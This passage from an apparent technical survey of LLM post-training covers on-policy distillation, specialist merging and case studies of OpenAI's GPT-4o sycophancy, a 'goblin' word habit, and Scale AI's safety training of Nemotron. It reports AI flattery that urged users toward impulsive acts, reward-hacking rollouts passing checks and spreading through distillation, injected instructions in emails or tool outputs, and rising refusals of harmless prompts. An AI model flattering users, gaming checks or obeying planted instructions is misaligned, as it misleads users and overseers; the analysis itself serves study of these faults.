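| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
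|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Again, the teacher for these prompts had already been through RLHF.

On-policy distillation loses some of its efficiency advantage when the student is an agent. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) points out that the student has to act in a live environment during training, while SFT can reuse recorded rollouts. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites evidence that SFT on the specialists' correct answers can recover most of the gain if the specialists have stayed close to the student. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) argues for a compromise in which the teacher grades student rollouts collected in advance.

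### Merging specialists into one model

In large models, on-policy distillation is mainly used to combine specialist models. Averaging the specialists' weights or running SFT on one domain after another often improves one skill but weakens another, which the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls a see-saw effect. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student model writes answers in every domain, and the specialist for each domain grades them. In a November 2026 talk, Lambert listed the latest GPT models among those that use it.

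The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists separate RL-trained teachers for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. When Xiaomi distilled its teachers into one model, the advantage of each token was

ln( T(v) / π(v) ) + α · A,

where T is the teacher for that domain, A is the ordinary RL advantage of the whole answer, and α sets how much it counts. The second term gives the student a reason to go beyond its teacher when the teacher is wrong.

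The table shows scores before and after this distillation. The best teacher was sometimes an SFT model or the student's own earlier version.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 (RL) | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 (RL) | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 (RL) | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 (SFT) | 45.4 |
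| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

The results only partly support Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in all domains. The claim holds for mathematics and nearly holds for software, where the student made up 5.6 of the 6.4 points between it and its teacher. In web research the student made up only about a third of the gap, and its creative writing got worse.

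Nemotron-Cascade 2 instead went through most of its RL stages one after another, with distillation in the middle to recover lost performance. The first stage, about 180 steps of RL on following instructions, brought the model to 83.1% on IFBench, a test of that skill, but lowered its human preference scores. Next came about 70 steps of RL on science questions, tool use and structured output. Yang and colleagues saw no losses on their benchmarks from mixing these tasks, but they say that RL with verifiable rewards often shortens a model's reasoning, which can hurt its mathematics.

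NVIDIA then distilled from three earlier checkpoints, each the best in some area. The mathematics teacher was the model after SFT, before any of NVIDIA's RL. After 40 to 50 steps, the student had recovered most of the performance it had lost. The remaining RL stages covered human preferences, long documents, programming contests and software engineering. The finished model scored 82.9% on IFBench, so it kept almost all of the gain from the first stage.

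DeepSeek's previous model had a final RL stage on a mixture of tasks. For V4, DeepSeek replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation from specialist models. Each specialist had its own SFT and RL, and DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different lengths of reasoning. The company says this method avoids the losses in performance that often come with merging weights or with mixed RL, but it gives no scores for a version of V4 trained with the mixed RL stage.

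Safety behaviour can pass through the same stage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging two experts into one student model, with one expert for reasoning and agentic tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Only one expert grades each rollout, depending on the type of task. If the agentic expert grades a rollout in which the student deletes the wrong files, the correction depends on what that expert would have done, regardless of how careful the other expert is.

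### Losses outside the training tasks

A student can match its teachers on the tasks used for distillation and still fall short on others. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first tested this with a tiny model trained on arithmetic problems of known length. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations produced a teacher that also improved on longer ones. The student acquired 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement on problems of the trained length, but only 76% to 86% on problems with 15 to 17 operations.

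The next experiment used Qwen3 8B, which had already been post-trained, and three sets of mathematics problems. On easier tests, the distilled students reached about 97% of their RL-trained teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, every method left the model worse than it started.

| Training | Average loss on harder problems, in points |
|---|---|
| RL on one dataset (the teachers) | 11.4 |
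| Distillation from one of those teachers | 8.6 |
| RL on mixed datasets | 15.7 |
| Distillation from several of those teachers | 11.2 |
| Distillation from Qwen3 32B | 3.0 |

Some of the teachers' loss follows from how Wang and colleagues sorted the tests, because they counted a test as familiar only if all three teachers kept at least 97% of the original score on it. The last row is stronger evidence. Qwen3 32B was better than the student on most of the tests, including the hard ones, and the student still got worse, so it can't simply have copied its teacher's losses. Training on broader data with a strong teacher removed the loss.

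Combining skills was difficult too. After distillation from a programming teacher and a long-document teacher, the student improved on tests of each skill, but on programming tasks that involved long documents, it did about as well as before and worse than either teacher.

### A model as its own teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher can be the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution, an error message or a document about how to behave. In the ice cube example, the teacher's 0.9 for "melt" might come from the student itself, with a note added to its prompt that the pan is hot. Training then moves the note's effect into the weights, so the model no longer needs the note in its prompt.

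OpenAI's deliberative alignment used an SFT version of this. In the on-policy version, the model writes an answer y to prompt x without the extra context c, and the same model grades each token with c in view. Added up over the answer, the advantages come to

ln( π(y | x, c) / π(y | x) ).

If the model's probabilities are consistent, then by Bayes' rule this equals the logarithm of the factor by which reading y multiplies the probability of c. An answer therefore scores well if it reads as though its writer knew the context.

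This method needs neither a larger model nor a reward, but somebody has to supply useful context, and the student can't learn to do more than the model does with that context. The student may also learn the wrong thing from a teacher that has the solution. Such a teacher may give a low probability to checking a result, which the student still needs to do, or a high probability to mentioning a solution that the student will never see.

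An earlier version of the model can also serve as the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3 8B on a mixture of company documents and chats, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the original Qwen3 8B on ordinary chat prompts then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company score to 41%. Nemotron 3 Ultra also used an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher in areas without a specialist, according to *Branch and Consolidate*. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the same use of a frozen copy of the student in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5.

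### Which method gets the credit

A model trained only by SFT may get its abilities, like its traits, from RL done on another model. Xiaomi's specialised checkpoints generated the answers in MiMo-V2-Flash's SFT data. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 reasoning models, which other companies trained with RL, generated most of the SFT data for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2. After SFT, Nemotron-Cascade 2 was so good at mathematics that NVIDIA used that checkpoint as the mathematics teacher. Crediting each skill to the stage in which it appeared would attribute nearly all of this mathematical ability to SFT and overlook the RL behind the data.

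A pretrained model may already have learned some reasoning from reasoning models' answers on the web. To control for this, DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The RL-trained version scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary post-trained version. RL can therefore improve reasoning in a model that had no reasoning model to copy. However, the score is far below those of distilled models, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a current model's ability ultimately comes from RL. Measuring that would require retraining the teacher models without RL and generating all their data again.

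Training on a model's outputs can pass on its faults as well as its abilities. Suppose that 45% of a model's rollouts solve a task honestly, 5% cheat in a way the check misses, and the rest fail. A filter that uses the same check keeps the first two groups, so cheating makes up 10% of the new SFT data, twice its original share. A separate check could catch some of these rollouts, but only if its designers know what to look for. R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which a test of the final answer can't detect. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

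On-policy distillation removes the check, but the student can still learn the teacher's faults. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL divergence "unhackable" because a low value always means that the student behaves as the teacher probably would. But if the teacher cheats, a student can get a perfect score by cheating just as often. The inherited traits in Gemini's SFT data suggest that less obvious tendencies can also spread between models. Xiaomi proposes sending distilled students back into RL to become the next teachers, so a fault that nobody filters out could persist through several generations of models.

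## How faults in released models were traced and corrected

OpenAI has described how it traced flattery in GPT-4o and a habit of mentioning goblins that lasted through several models. Scale AI, which sells training data and post-training, has described how it made two of NVIDIA's open Nemotron models safer. None of these repairs was a controlled experiment, and the developers often changed several things at once.

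### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

In its shorter first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to the longer account, OpenAI takes a pretrained model, runs SFT on ideal answers from people or existing models, and then runs RL with several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's document on how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings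 in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of users.

OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings probably added to the problem, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If developers add one new signal with a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. If they add both, each with a quarter of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.05 lower, and RL starts to favour flattery.

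OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it reports no training run without the new signal. The signal probably strengthened an existing tendency. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story with a verdict already filled in as the assistant's answer, then had the user disagree without offering new evidence.

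In most lineages, models were already changing their verdicts when users disagreed before post-training began. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B was 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. After 2,000 steps of mid-training on data that included instructions, the difference was 59 points. Post-training then increased the difference in some models and reduced it in others, typically by about 11 points. The study covers changed verdicts in open models, not flattery in GPT-4o, but its results make it unlikely that user ratings created the behaviour from nothing.

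OpenAI's checks before the release had missed the problem. Results on the standard tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI went ahead because of these users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests use, among other measures, the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on that measure, so the test was a poor check on the new reward signal.

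As an immediate repair, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Neither step involved training. OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

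OpenAI addressed sycophancy through training in GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The card notes that a system prompt is easy to change but affects a model's answers less than post-training does.

| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better) |
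|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

OpenAI also measured sycophancy in answers sampled from real conversations during an early A/B test. It was 69% less common with the fast GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. These results are better evidence than the scores on fixed prompts, because training had rewarded low sycophancy on similar prompts. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than this reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect.

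An average score can also hide changes in which questions a model yields on. Huang and Cai found that models trained from the same base model yielded on different questions, and that these patterns formed mostly during each model's own post-training. Two models with the same average score may therefore need different corrections.

### The goblins

OpenAI's next case began with complaints that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in its answers asked colleagues to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The models used the words mainly in metaphors, and the increase did not look especially alarming at first. Users and staff noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

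The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

The prompt asked for playful language, which could explain some of the creature words, such as "goblin". To find out whether training was also responsible, OpenAI compared answers produced during RL for the same task, with and without those words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded these words, as it had earlier rewarded flattery, but this time it could identify one specific reward signal.

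OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during RL, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. We would expect this if training had raised the logits of these words regardless of prompt, because the same rise in logit multiplies the frequency of any rare word by about the same factor. The habit could therefore spread within RL itself, before anybody reused the model's answers.

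OpenAI also describes a second route, through SFT. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins. The model then produces more rollouts that mention goblins, and developers use some of them as SFT data, which makes the next model more likely to mention goblins. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

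The evidence for this second route is weaker. The search found examples containing goblins in the SFT data, but it did not show how much those examples contributed to GPT-5.5's habit. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to train a second version without them.

A separate experiment confirms that examples alone can create the habit. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train small Llama and Qwen models on answers that always included the word "goblin". They trained each model under one of 15 system prompts, then tested it on new questions under other prompts. Models trained under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins under many other prompts. Models trained under some of the more unusual prompts mostly mentioned goblins only under the prompt used in training.

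The researchers attribute this to how close each prompt keeps the model to its default persona, which they measured from the model's activations before training. They trained 120 models on four behaviours, including flattery and reward hacking. The further a prompt moved the model from its default, the more the new behaviour was limited to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

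This suggests why even a few reused rollouts could matter. If developers remove the Nerdy prompt before adding a Nerdy answer to the SFT data, they train the default assistant directly to mention goblins. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the prompts.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins from training and filtered out training data containing the creature words. Filters often fail to remove traits, as the experiments on Gemini's blackmail and date confusion showed, but a specific word is much easier to find than a tendency to roleplay. A filter for "goblin" alone would still have missed other creature words, such as "raccoon".

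These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed that it kept mentioning goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the company added an instruction to suppress these references. OpenAI also published a command that removed the instruction for users who wanted the references back.

To check the result, OpenAI tracked the words in real conversations. They appeared less often in GPT-5.4 when the Nerdy personality was retired, but more often again in GPT-5.5, which had never offered that personality. Removing the prompt had hidden much of the habit, but the training process still produced it. As of its April 2026 account, OpenAI had no results from a model trained with both fixes, the new rewards and the filtered data.

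### Making Nemotron safer

Scale AI's work started from test results rather than user complaints. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published a list of the risks to companies of using open-weight models. Scale chose four risks on which open models had scored poorly or for which no public test existed. Scale's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency whose computer is cut off from outside networks. The analyst might ask for a summary of reports on an accident at a chemical plant, then ask how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise. No outside filter can block the second request, so the model itself has to tell the two apart.

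Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) presents the same results alongside an offer to post-train models for businesses and government agencies. Scale therefore has a commercial interest in the results, and it built several of the tests itself. But it paired requests that a model should refuse with similar ones that it should answer, so a model couldn't score well by refusing everything.

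The table shows the three risks for which Scale reports results from before and after training.

| Risk and measure | Model | Before | After | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse, risk score (lower is better) | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 25.8 | 15.3 | Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 8.0% to 12.5% |
| Profiling people, requests declined | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 8% | 59% | Completed 99.8% of the lawful versions, as before |
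| Wasting tokens, planted instructions ignored | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 47% | 93% | No loss in capability |

To reduce adversarial misuse, where users try to get help with weapons or attacks, Scale began with SFT on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts written by its red team. It then used open-weight models to generate more tasks and examples of reasoning, and continued training with DPO. With reasoning on, SFT alone lowered the risk score to 20.8, and the model refused no more often than before. The further training lowered the score by another 5.5 points, but the model then refused about 22 more of the 500 harmless prompts. With reasoning off, the risk score fell from 56.4 to 38.1, still much higher than the model's score with reasoning on before this training.

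Profiling means sorting people by traits the model guesses, such as religion or national origin. Here Scale used RL with group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), an algorithm related to GRPO. The trained model also declined 54% of profiling requests in tenant screening and enforcement, two areas Scale had left out of the training data, so it had learned more than a list of forbidden tasks. Its scores for following instructions stayed the same within the margin of error. It refused slightly more harmless requests on one benchmark and left slightly more questions unanswered on another. The training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186. The trained model still went along with 41% of the profiling requests on the first try.

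The third risk is that attackers hide instructions in emails or tool outputs to make a model produce a lot of useless text, which costs money. Scale AI reports that post-training made the model ignore more of these instructions and cut the cost of running it under such attacks by more than 70%.

Scale has measured a problem with overreliance, the fourth risk, but has not yet reported a fix. Its new test checks whether a model points out that a fact is missing instead of guessing. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning pointed out the missing fact 86% of the time with reasoning on and 37% with it off. Scale says more training would aim to close this gap.

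### Whether examples or rewards could have made each repair

SFT examples alone would probably not have fixed GPT-4o's flattery for long. If the combined reward still favoured flattering answers, RL would have worked against any restraint they had taught. Changing the reward alone could plausibly have been enough, because the model could already write less flattering answers and RL only had to make them more common. GPT-5's results are consistent with this, but OpenAI also ran SFT on GPT-5 and doesn't report how sycophantic the model was before RL.

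Removing the goblins required changes to both the reward and the SFT data. If OpenAI had only cleaned the data, the Nerdy reward would have produced new goblins for the next dataset. Without the reward, the model could still have learned the habit from old rollouts, since Zhao and colleagues produced it from examples alone. A new penalty for creature words might have worked without cleaning the data, but the grader would have had to detect when a user wanted a story about a goblin.

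Nemotron's faults were different because Scale was strengthening behaviour the models already showed sometimes. Training on examples alone produced nearly half of the reduction in adversarial misuse, with no rise in refusals. The rest came from training on a mixture of new examples and preference pairs, so the results don't show whether more supervised fine-tuning would have done as well.

RL worked for profiling without a new round of SFT, probably because Bolt already declined 8% of requests. If it declined each request with that probability, 16 attempts would include at least one refusal about 74% of the time, often enough for RL to reinforce refusing. SFT on good refusals might have worked too. The RL run cost $186, so Scale could test this cheaply by running SFT on the same prompts.
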